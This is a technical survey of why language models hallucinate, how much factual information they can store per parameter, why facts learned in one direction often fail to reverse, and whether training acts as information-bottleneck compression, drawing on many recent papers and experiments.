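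They then trained adapters for Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 random identity numbers or 10,000 real book numbers (ISBNs). All twelve runs came within 14–22% of the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but did not reduce the memory required. However, the false ISBNs had real prefixes and valid check digits, so knowing how ISBNs work could hardly have helped the model tell them from real ones. In one run, an adapter with 208,896 weights stored about 34,000 bits after 80 passes through the data. That is more than the 27,000 bits in Wang and colleagues' 8,192 facts, which supports the suspicion that their much larger adapters had unused capacity.

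Both experiments trained models on examples labelled true or false, then had them judge whether a given claim was true. A chatbot has to produce the answer itself, and its pretraining text has no such labels. The results confirm the predicted pattern of scores in the simpler task, but they don't show how many of a chatbot's errors arise this way.

Even a model with billions of parameters has limited memory for facts, because it must also store grammar and other regularities. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, proved that the more information a model commits to rules under a fixed budget, the less remains for facts that follow from no rule. They describe hallucination in this setting as unwanted generalization, because the model extends its confidence from facts it has seen to claims that merely resemble them. A model can therefore generalize well and still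 be poor at telling true claims from false ones.

### False answers without a memory limit

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain false answers without assuming any shortage of memory. They argue that pretraining creates the errors and later grading preserves them. They assume that all the training text is true and ask what a good predictor of such text will produce.

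Any base model can also serve as a judge of truth. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. We label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and test this rule on an equal mix of true statements and randomly chosen errors. If the rule misclassifies a fraction $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ of them (the subscript stands for "is it valid"), then the share of errors in text the model generates satisfies

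$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The middle term is small when a question has many wrong answers and few valid ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies, by comparing how often generated text and real text fall above the threshold. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because otherwise rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss.

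For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this leads to a more concrete bound, which refines a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next item in a sample will be new as the share of items seen exactly once so far. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text will belong to people the model has never read about. A well-calibrated base model produces such statements at about the same rate, and almost all its dates for these people are wrong, so it should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. The exact theorem subtracts corrections of about 1 percentage point with a billion training examples and 12 with a million.

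Unlimited memory would not help. A model that only repeated its training text would make no errors, but it would predict new text badly because it would give no probability to statements about anyone it had not read about. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucination by using a database of questions and answers, plus a calculator, and responding "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would also predict text poorly.

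Post-training could teach a model to behave more like that program. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are graded discourages this. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, guessing can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy, but if wrong answers lost a point, it would score −51 out of 100 and the newer model −4.

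The proposed remedy is to put the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points and declining scores zero, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.75$, for example, the penalty is 3 points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested such rules on four leading models of late 2025. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but with a penalty of 3 points or more, all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

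### Which errors each account covers

Kalai and colleagues' pretraining argument and the guessing term in Wang and colleagues' bound can both explain, without a theory of memory, why a model gives a wrong birthday for someone the training text never mentions. Errors about facts that appear often are harder to explain. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, so few of them should count as seen only once, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network may represent publication titles less reliably than a database would. That explanation is close to lossy storage, but nobody has shown that a shortage of space causes these errors, and a user would see the same result if the model had stored a reference but failed to recall it.

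Memory limits cannot explain why a model declines more questions when the stated penalty for wrong answers rises, because its weights stay the same. They also don't explain errors in counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 often answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to the model receiving text as tokens instead of individual letters. Models also repeat false statements from their training text, a cause that both accounts exclude by assuming the text is true.

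Papers differ on whether abstention can remove false answers. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can decline to answer, and that this may be easier for a small model than a large one. For example, a model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori. This works when a simple rule identifies all the questions the model can't answer. But no such rule exists for a model that has stored half the birthdays it read, so it must also use memory to record whose birthdays it has stored. Guo and Li calculate how much memory this takes.

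Another test by Kalai and colleagues gives some idea of how much abstention helps in practice. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions, and right answers fell from 49% to 42%. The weights did not change, so most of GPT-5's false answers were avoidable without more memory. These avoidable errors also don't fit Guo and Li's theorem well, because a model that holds a false claim with the same confidence as a fact should usually give the same answer twice. The remaining 14% could include errors of that kind. The theorem also predicts that any filter will lose some right answers once memory is in full use, as happened here.

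Retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before answering, changes the problem more fundamentally because the facts no longer have to fit in the weights. Errors then depend on whether the search finds the right document and the model reads it correctly. Long documents can bring back a similar difficulty. When Wang and colleagues put many facts into a prompt and asked, in different words, about one near the middle, errors rose with the number of facts, though they offer this only as an analogy to limited storage. Retrieval also does not remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds no record of someone's birthday, a test that counts only right answers still rewards making up a date.

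## Experiments on how much a model can store

Theorems about limited memory take the number of available bits as given. That number is hard to measure in a real network trained on ordinary text, because nobody knows how much information the text contains or how much of it a model could infer instead of storing. Researchers therefore train models on random data. A list of a million random digits contains 3.32 million bits and has no pattern to exploit, so a model that can recite it must have stored that much. As the dataset grows, the amount stored eventually levels off at the model's storage capacity, usually given in bits per parameter.

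### Invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, drawn at random from fixed lists. With 200 possible birth cities, the city takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits, and all six facts take 47.6 bits. A program turned the facts into English, choosing from 50 sentence templates for each fact.

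Only the tokens that carry facts count towards capacity, since predicting the rest of a stock sentence shows only that the model knows the template. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, the bits stored per parameter are

$$R = \frac{N(\log_2 N_0 - \ell_{\text{name}}) + N(47.6 - \ell_{\text{facts}})}{P}$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and the two $\ell$ terms are the model's average losses, in bits, on a person's name and facts. Partial knowledge counts, so a model that narrows a birth city down to two equally likely candidates has stored 6.6 of the 7.6 bits needed to specify it.

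Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models at every scale stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned a dataset almost perfectly if it required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. A million biographies contain about 55 million bits, including the names, so a model with roughly 30 million parameters can learn them.

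With 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the finished weights from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Models that saw each biography in only one wording stored nearly as much information, but they could answer almost no questions about the biographies, even after training on sample questions about other people.

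Extra computation did not increase capacity, but it helped models combine what they had stored. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeated the biography test with models that run each token through the same layers four times. They stored about 2 bits per parameter, the same as ordinary models of equal size. On arithmetic problems that required combining several memorized results, looping a two-layer network six times raised its accuracy from 21.5% to 98.1%.

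### Random strings

Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings of tokens instead of natural language. The conference version of their paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, estimates the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. In all, the team trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) used the same method in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, with strings of 64 tokens. Each token was equally likely to be any of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. If a trained model's probabilities encode one of these strings in 300 bits, the model has stored 404 bits about it. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored random strings the models had never seen and found that the models had stored less than a quarter of a bit about each.

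A model with 2.2 million parameters stored 3.95 bits per parameter when all its weights were trained, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found using 32-bit numbers. Short experiments underestimate capacity, because the amount stored rose from 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps to 3.62 after 64,000, and was still rising slowly at 256,000.

Adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained weight. The rank-4 adapter got 88% of Wang, Xu and Guo's 28,672 random digits wrong, but at 2 bits per weight it could have held about 60 times as much information as the digits contain. This supports the suspicion that it was undertrained rather than too small.

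A random string has no patterns to generalize from, so everything a model stores about it is memorization. Real text does have such patterns, so Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model. If encoding a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model alone and 150 with both models, the 50 bits saved count as unintended memorization. This method separates memorization from generalization only as well as the reference model allows. If the reference model had not learned French, the trained model's general knowledge of French would be counted as memorization of every French passage.

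### Why the estimates differ

The two experiments measure different things. The biography score leaves out the sentence templates, which a model also has to store, while the random-string score counts every bit. The cues also differ, because a random string always appears in the same order, but a model has to produce a birth date after many different wordings.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues tested models on facts that were not written as sentences. Each fact was a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France", but with random pairings. They looked for the narrowest one-layer network that could recall every fact in a dataset. A network's width is the number of values it uses to represent a token. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact and searched automatically for the best training settings.

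The number of facts a model could store grew exponentially with its width. A width of 19 was enough for 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may hold substantially more knowledge than previously estimated.

Their own count of all the parameters gives little support for this. The network had only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which holds 19 numbers for each entity and relation. At 32 bits each, those 4,617 parameters could hold less than 150,000 bits, so most of the facts must have been in the table, which had about 316,000 parameters. With every parameter counted, storage levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. The table also grew with the dataset, because every new entity got its own token, whereas an ordinary language model has a fixed vocabulary.

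This result came from data with no English to learn, so the capacity used to learn English is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 2 and 3.6. Requiring perfect recall may have lowered the figure, because the measure did not count partial knowledge. No experiment has yet isolated the cause.

Two other experiments produced lower figures. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) used random strings of 100 bits, some much more frequent than others, and counted a string as stored once a model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small models on questions with random answers.

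| Experiment | Material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 to 2.3 at best |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | about 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings | about 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random token strings, all weights trained | 3.95 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, perfect recall | 2.04 to 2.19 |
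| Nguyen and colleagues | Random bits, unequal frequencies | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers | about 0.8 |

Most of these experiments found that storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The number of bits per parameter depends on the material, the training and what counts as stored.

### When the data no longer fit

At Morris and colleagues' rate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can hold about 3.6 million bits. That allows 3,600 bits for each of 1,000 passages, enough to store short ones whole, but only 3.6 bits for each of a million passages. With so little room per passage, storing general rules is a better use of space than storing details, as in Pan and colleagues' theory.

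Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger datasets and found that the models memorized until their capacity was full. Beyond that point, unintended memorization fell and the models began to generalize. *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (2026) reports a similar shift in diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted text. With little training data, they restored training passages perfectly and failed on new ones. As the data grew, their scores on training and new passages converged, though the larger model needed more data to reach that point.

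Generalization can also begin long before a model reaches its storage capacity. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) followed small models through training on strings of six tokens from an invented grammar. Random guessing requires 35.4 bits per string, and a perfect model of the grammar requires 20.9. Any further saving on the training strings must come from memorizing them. Early in training, the code lengths for training strings and new strings fell together towards 20.9 bits. The larger models went below that level on the training strings only later, and they became worse at predicting new ones.

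Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott present this as evidence against Morris and colleagues' account. But both results can be true, because one comes from following single models over time and the other from comparing datasets of different sizes. A model may learn the grammar first and then, if it has capacity left and training continues, memorize the examples.

Song and Ye's experiment more directly challenges the idea that capacity controls the switch. They trained models on half of all division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. With 113 numbers, memorizing the training answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits, which should fit in a model with about 55,000 parameters. Yet some models with more than enough room to memorize these answers solved unseen problems just as soon.

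Learning speed predicted the switch better than capacity did. Song and Ye separately measured how long each model took to memorize random answers and how long it took to learn division. Models began to memorize before generalizing at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than learning division. A shortage of space can push a model towards general rules, but a model may also learn a rule because that is faster than memorizing the answers.

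Models do not always exploit a regularity that would save space. In some of Basareh and colleagues' datasets, certain facts followed from others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". These datasets fitted into narrower networks than random facts did when the team tuned the training settings thoroughly, but not when it tuned only the learning rate and batch size.

### An 8-billion-parameter model and its corpus

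At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 28.8 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 3.6 \text{ gigabytes}$$

At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store 2 gigabytes. Its weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so even the higher estimate is less than a quarter of the file's size.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.0 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If those tokens average 4.4 bytes, as Olmo 3's do, the text comes to 66 terabytes, more than 18,000 times the model's estimated capacity. Lossless compression to 8.9% of that size, the rate Llama 2 7B achieved on Wikipedia, would still leave 5.9 terabytes, or about 1,600 times the capacity. The model can store an average of 1 bit per 520 tokens. It therefore falls even further short of storing the whole corpus than the size of its weights suggests, whether its capacity is 2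 or 3.6 bits per parameter.

A novel that compresses to 400,000 bits would use about 1/72,000 of the same capacity, so the limit does not rule out word-for-word recall of some books. Allen-Zhu and Li guess from word counts that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a 7-billion-parameter model. Their figure covers facts, not exact wording.

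Applying these rates to an 8-billion-parameter model is also an extrapolation, since the largest models in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters. Guo and Li argue that a model's capacity for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than its parameter count, partly because rules take up some of the same space. This matters for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses the 2-bit and 3.6-bit figures to estimate the size of closed models from their recall of obscure facts.

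### What fills the space

Nguyen and colleagues found that models memorized the most frequent strings first, then progressively rarer ones, and that larger models reached rarer strings. When the team replaced all the strings with new random ones, the models learned the new set faster than the first, and the largest one-layer model memorized some strings after a single exposure. Earlier memorization evidently made later memorization easier, so the number of exposures needed is not fixed at 1,000.

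Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks at chosen frequencies. Only the larger models learned tasks that were both rare and complex. In simpler experiments, small networks learned part of a rare task each time it appeared, then lost it while training on common tasks. The networks were large enough to learn the rare task on its own, but the common tasks took up the resources needed for the rare one.

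A model can fail to store facts even when it has spare capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored 20 times less useful information than they did without the extra text. They also learned almost nothing about the other people, so the extra text had slowed learning without using up the models' capacity. Extra text that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm. Marking the start of each useful biography with a special token, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

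## Experiments on facts learned in one direction only

A language model trained on "A is B" can answer questions about A and still fail to produce A when asked about B. This failure, called the reversal curse, is relevant to what a model compresses, because a compressor of facts could answer questions about either Alice or Bob after recording only once that they are married.

### Invented celebrities and real parents

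Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, used GPT-4 to invent celebrities and paired each name at random with a unique description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 models, training them further on a small dataset of these facts. The name always came first in 30 facts, and the description always came first in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept its order. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such statements can be reversed.

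The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, named the right person for 96.7% of descriptions when the description had come first in training, but for 0.0% when the name had come first. Given the name and asked for the description, it scored 50.0% on facts trained in that order and 0.1% on the others. When tested on names in the reverse of the training order, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one, so it had not even partly learned the reverse direction. Smaller GPT-3 models and Meta's Llama-1 7B failed in the same way, and a much larger dataset did not help.

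The team also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker, because GPT-4's training text is unknown, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to reveal information about private individuals. Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, showed a similar gap.

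### The same fact in the prompt

Models easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared this with reversing facts learned through fine-tuning, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the invented celebrities. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model chose the right name from four options almost every time. After fine-tuning on the same data, it was almost never right, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it always preferred names that it had been trained to produce after a description.

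In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in small models trained from scratch. They added a stand-in for a search engine that always placed the relevant training document in the prompt, among some irrelevant ones. The models reversed facts very well with this stand-in but scored close to zero without it. The models also needed practice from training documents that stated a fact in both directions. Without any such documents, accuracy with the search was only about 12%.

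The problem extends beyond reversal. In another of their experiments, each training document contained a codebook matching 40 input symbols with output symbols, a message encoded with that codebook, or both. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message. The models could recite the definition, and they could encode those symbols when it was in the prompt. Without it in the prompt, they failed to apply that skill to the definition stored in their weights.

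### Why learning B from A does not teach A from B

The training loss explains much of this. For the sentence "Alice's husband is Bob", it is

$$-\log_2 P(\text{Alice}) - \log_2 P(\text{'s husband is} \mid \text{Alice}) - \log_2 P(\text{Bob} \mid \text{Alice's husband is})$$

This sum does not include the probability of "Alice" after "Bob's wife is". Training lowers the loss by making Bob more likely given Alice, and the loss does not directly reward the reverse unless some text has the names in that order. Berglund and colleagues call the weight update "myopic" for this reason. The update could still improve the reverse direction as a side effect, because both directions use the same weights, so the loss alone does not determine whether the model learns the reverse.

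Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, worked out what happens to the weights in a simplified one-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In this model, the trained weights amount to a table of how strongly each input name supports each output name. For one couple, it has four entries:

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
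|---|---|---|
| **Output: Alice** | Alice to Alice | Bob to Alice (reverse) |
| **Output: Bob** | Alice to Bob (forward) | Bob to Bob |

Many tables fit the training data. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, favours those with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the strengths of the independent patterns that make up a table. A low norm means a simple table. If the forward entry has to be 1, the norm is 1 when the other entries are zero and 2 when the reverse entry is also 1, so the simplest table leaves the reverse fact out. Ma and colleagues proved that a model trained only on forward facts about many couples gives every candidate wife the same score.

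The proposed remedy is an "identity bridge", extra training sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they force the Alice-to-Alice and Bob-to-Bob entries up to 1 as well. The norm is now about 2.24 if the reverse entry is 0 and only 2 if it is 1, because a table of four equal entries is a single pattern. The preference for simple weights therefore produces the reverse fact, where before it worked against it. The proof also assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites.

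In a real model the remedy worked only partly. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 randomly matched couples, and the added sentences raised its accuracy on reverse questions from zero to about 50%. The team had to use sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" because the simpler "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. The longer sentence sometimes led the model to answer that the wife of Bob is Bob. Accuracy also depended heavily on the length of the names. It was close to 100% when every name was a single token and 10% when names had three tokens.

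Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found an even sharper contrast. They trained models on facts about many people in both directions, so the models could learn the rule, then tested them on other people whose facts had appeared in only one direction. Ordinary transformers usually ranked the right answer at or near the top when a single symbol represented each person, but their accuracy was 0.0% when each person had a two-token name.

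Wang and Sun suspect that a transformer forms one internal representation of a person when it reads the name and a different, unconnected one when it is about to output the name. To test this, they built a model that predicts the internal representation of the next person instead of the tokens of the name. The model learned to reverse facts, though it got worse as more people shared a first or last name. However, the design relied on knowing in advance where in the network each person's representation would be, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

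### Training on the missing direction

The more common remedy is to train the model to predict A from B. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues had a model write reversed versions of the training facts and added these to the fine-tuning data, which raised accuracy on the celebrity test to nearly the level reached when the facts were in the prompt. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards, with names kept intact.

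Masked training, which hides some of the tokens and trains the model to restore them, has a similar effect without any new sentences. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested two versions in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. One used models that process the text on both sides of a gap. The other used left-to-right models that first receive a copy of the sentence with tokens hidden and then predict the complete sentence. All the test facts appeared in one direction only, and models trained the ordinary way scored near zero on them.

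| Accuracy on reverse questions | Text visible on both sides | Left to right, with masked copy | A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the models had to be trained to predict A from B. When the team hid other parts of "A is B" but never A itself, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets, even though the models could see text on both sides of the hidden parts.

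Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for signs that the successful models stored each fact once. They recorded the models' internal states when answering the forward and the reverse question about the same fact, and found that the two states were far apart. They also trained a simple classifier on the difference between the two states, to check whether a fixed step led from any fact to its reverse. The classifier could not distinguish these differences from the differences between a fact and certain other facts. The models seem to have learned a second entry for each fact, but the classifier could detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated link between the two entries remains possible.

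Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens in any order, also reverse facts better than ordinary models do. The usual explanation is that they learn to predict A from B when A is hidden in "A is B". Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that this explanation is incomplete. B is to the right of the hidden A in training but to the left of it in the reverse question, "B is ...", so learning the first prediction need not improve the second.

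They show how it can in a one-layer model. The support that B gives to A as the hidden token is a product,

$$\alpha_{i,j}\, Y_{A,B}$$

where $Y_{A,B}$ is a stored association from B to A, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention that the hidden position $i$ pays to position $j$, where B stands. The stored association does not depend on position, so training with B on the right strengthens it for questions with B on the left too. Whether the model can use it then depends on attention. After training on one order only, one-layer diffusion models got 34% to 56% of reverse questions right, depending on the length of the sequence, while ordinary left-to-right models got none. With a way of encoding positions that keeps attention more alike in the two arrangements, accuracy on the shorter sequences rose above 99%.

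This fits with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding of two entries. The diffusion model uses the same association from B to A in both word orders. It learns the association from A to B separately, as a different number, $Y_{B,A}$, when B is the hidden token. Larger diffusion models still fail on some reversals. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether a reverse association is available in a model from whether asking the reverse question can retrieve it.

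### Word order or meaning

A model might also fail on reversed questions because it has not learned that "son" is the inverse of "father". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this possibility from the effect of word order by training models from scratch on invented families. The training text stated each relation in both directions for most families, but in only one direction, such as "A is the father of B", for the test families.

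To answer "Who is the son of A?", the model must know how "son" relates to "father", but the names stay in the trained order, A before B. At best, models answered more than 95% of such questions correctly. They did far worse on "Who is the father of B?", which uses the same word as the training sentence but reverses the names. They also did worse in reverse order on relations such as "friend", which mean the same in both directions. When the training text gave people's jobs in both orders, the gap almost disappeared.

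So the models had learned what the words mean and could apply this to facts in their weights, but they couldn't start from the second name. These results come from sentences built from a few templates, but they rule out ignorance of inverse relations as the main cause of the failure in this setting.

### Would a good compressor store the relation once?

Recording a random matching of 1,000 wives with 1,000 husbands takes about 8,500 bits. Anyone with that list can read it in either direction, so an ideal compressor would store 8,500 bits and a short rule for reversing the facts. A model that learns each direction separately stores about 17,000 bits. A model that has learned only the forward direction still has all the information, since we could find Bob's wife by asking it for the husband of each of the 1,000 women. It therefore has enough memory for the facts, and its failure to reverse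 them suggests that models compress patterns of the form "after this text, that text follows", with a fact and its reverse as two separate patterns.

One objection is that a good compressor of text should behave this way. If web pages almost never introduce Tom Cruise through his mother, storing the reverse fact saves almost nothing. Golovneva and colleagues report that the failure persists even with trillions of training tokens, and they attribute this to Zipf's law, which describes the long tail of rare facts. A fact with few mentions may never appear in the other order. Berglund and colleagues reply that people often vary the order, sometimes within one document, so a good predictor should treat "A is B" as evidence that "B is A" will appear. This reply is reasonable for common facts, but it doesn't answer the objection for obscure ones.

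But rarity cannot explain the failures in *Latent learning*. That experiment had 20,000 facts about 1,000 entities, and the training data included the reverse of all but 200. With 1,000 possible answers, each reversed fact takes up to about 10 bits to store, so learning a rule for reversal could have saved nearly 200,000 bits. The models still scored close to zero when tested on the 200 reversals they had not seen.

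Training does little to push a model toward that saving because, as with the digits of π, the loss doesn't include the model's size. The rule helps only on first encounters or when space is short. Even a shortage of space may not be enough, since Basareh and colleagues' networks needed careful tuning before they took advantage of facts that followed from others.

These results don't show that transformers can only store facts in one direction. Wang and Sun's models learned the rule when each person was a single symbol. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models did better than chance on reversals when the facts belonged to a wider body of knowledge about categories and their properties. A model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can classify an eagle as a bird because it associates wings with birds, without reversing the first statement.

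## What the internal representations keep and discard

The reversal failure suggests that models record patterns in text more readily than relations in the world. Researchers look for more direct evidence in what a network computes between reading one token and predicting the next. At every token, each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called an internal state or representation. If training is a form of lossy compression, these states should keep only some of the information in the text.

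### The information bottleneck

In 2000, Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed a definition of good lossy compression, the information bottleneck. A representation should keep what the input says about the output and drop everything else. If $X$ is the input, $Y$ the output and $Z$ the representation, the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. The best representation minimizes

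$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a bit about the output is worth. When $\beta$ is close to zero, it is best to keep nothing, and when it is very large, it is best to keep everything relevant. This is a rate-distortion problem in which the error is the information lost about the output.

Suppose the input is one of eight equally likely nouns, four singular and four plural, and the output is "is" or "are" to match. A representation that identifies the noun holds 3 bits about the input, but only 1 of them helps to predict the output. A representation that records only whether the noun is plural holds 1 bit and predicts just as well. No representation can hold more bits about the output than about the input, because it is computed only from the input.

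Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied the information bottleneck to neural networks in 2015. The theory predicts two phases of training, which *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes as a quick fitting phase that raises $I(Y;Z)$ and a long compression phase that lowers $I(X;Z)$. The second phase was supposed to explain why networks generalize. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks in 2017.

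Andrew Saxe and colleagues soon disputed this, finding that the compression phase depended on the network's activation function. The 2017 networks used one that squeezes large values towards −1 or 1, which makes the states for different inputs nearly equal. Networks with other common activation functions often showed no compression phase, and some generalized well without it. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) adds that fitting and compression may happen in parallel, and that one group found consistent compression only in the output layer.

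Information loss is also hard to measure. A network without randomness usually gives different inputs at least slightly different states, so in exact arithmetic it may lose nothing. To measure a loss, researchers sort the states into bins, and the result depends on the bins they choose. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) notes that the two phases may come from this binning. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues traced the apparent loss to states clustering together, and found that networks could generalize without this clustering.

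### Two phases in a large language model

Conklin and colleagues looked for the two phases in language models, using an estimate cheap enough for large networks. They ran each model on 10,000 passages of web text and kept only the direction of each internal state, ignoring its length. They then picked 100 random directions and divided each state among them, with larger shares for closer directions. The average shares form a probability distribution. Its entropy, $H(Z)$, is high when the states are spread out and low when they bunch together. Repeating the calculation for states with the same label $x$, such as all those at the word "bank", gives the mutual information:

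$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - \sum_x P(x)\,H(Z \mid X = x)$$

Conklin and colleagues used single tokens or runs of two to four tokens as labels for $X$ and $Y$. Ideally, $X$ would be all the preceding text and $Y$ all the text that follows, but most long passages occur only once, which leaves no repeated occurrences to average over. The estimates therefore cannot show whether a state keeps, say, the topic of a page or a name from three paragraphs earlier.

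In OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, information about both the input and the output rose early in training. As the loss leveled off, information about the input token slowly fell while information about the output held steady, as the theory predicts. With longer labels, both fell. The 32-billion-parameter version followed a similar path, but the 1-billion-parameter version completed only the first phase and then drifted away from optimal compression.

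Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress. But in their own results for Pythia, an older family of models, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed late in training, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding. Both had trained on about 300 billion tokens, 7.5% of what OLMo 2 1B received, so any threshold must depend on the amount of training data as well as model size.

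The claim that models approach "optimal" compression also depends on an approximation. Conklin and colleagues measure optimality as $I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z)$, which is 1 when all the information the representation holds about the input is also information about the output. They could not compute the true limit for the largest vocabularies, and it may be lower than 1. Some of their four-token estimates were above 1, which is impossible for exact values, so the estimates are noisy.

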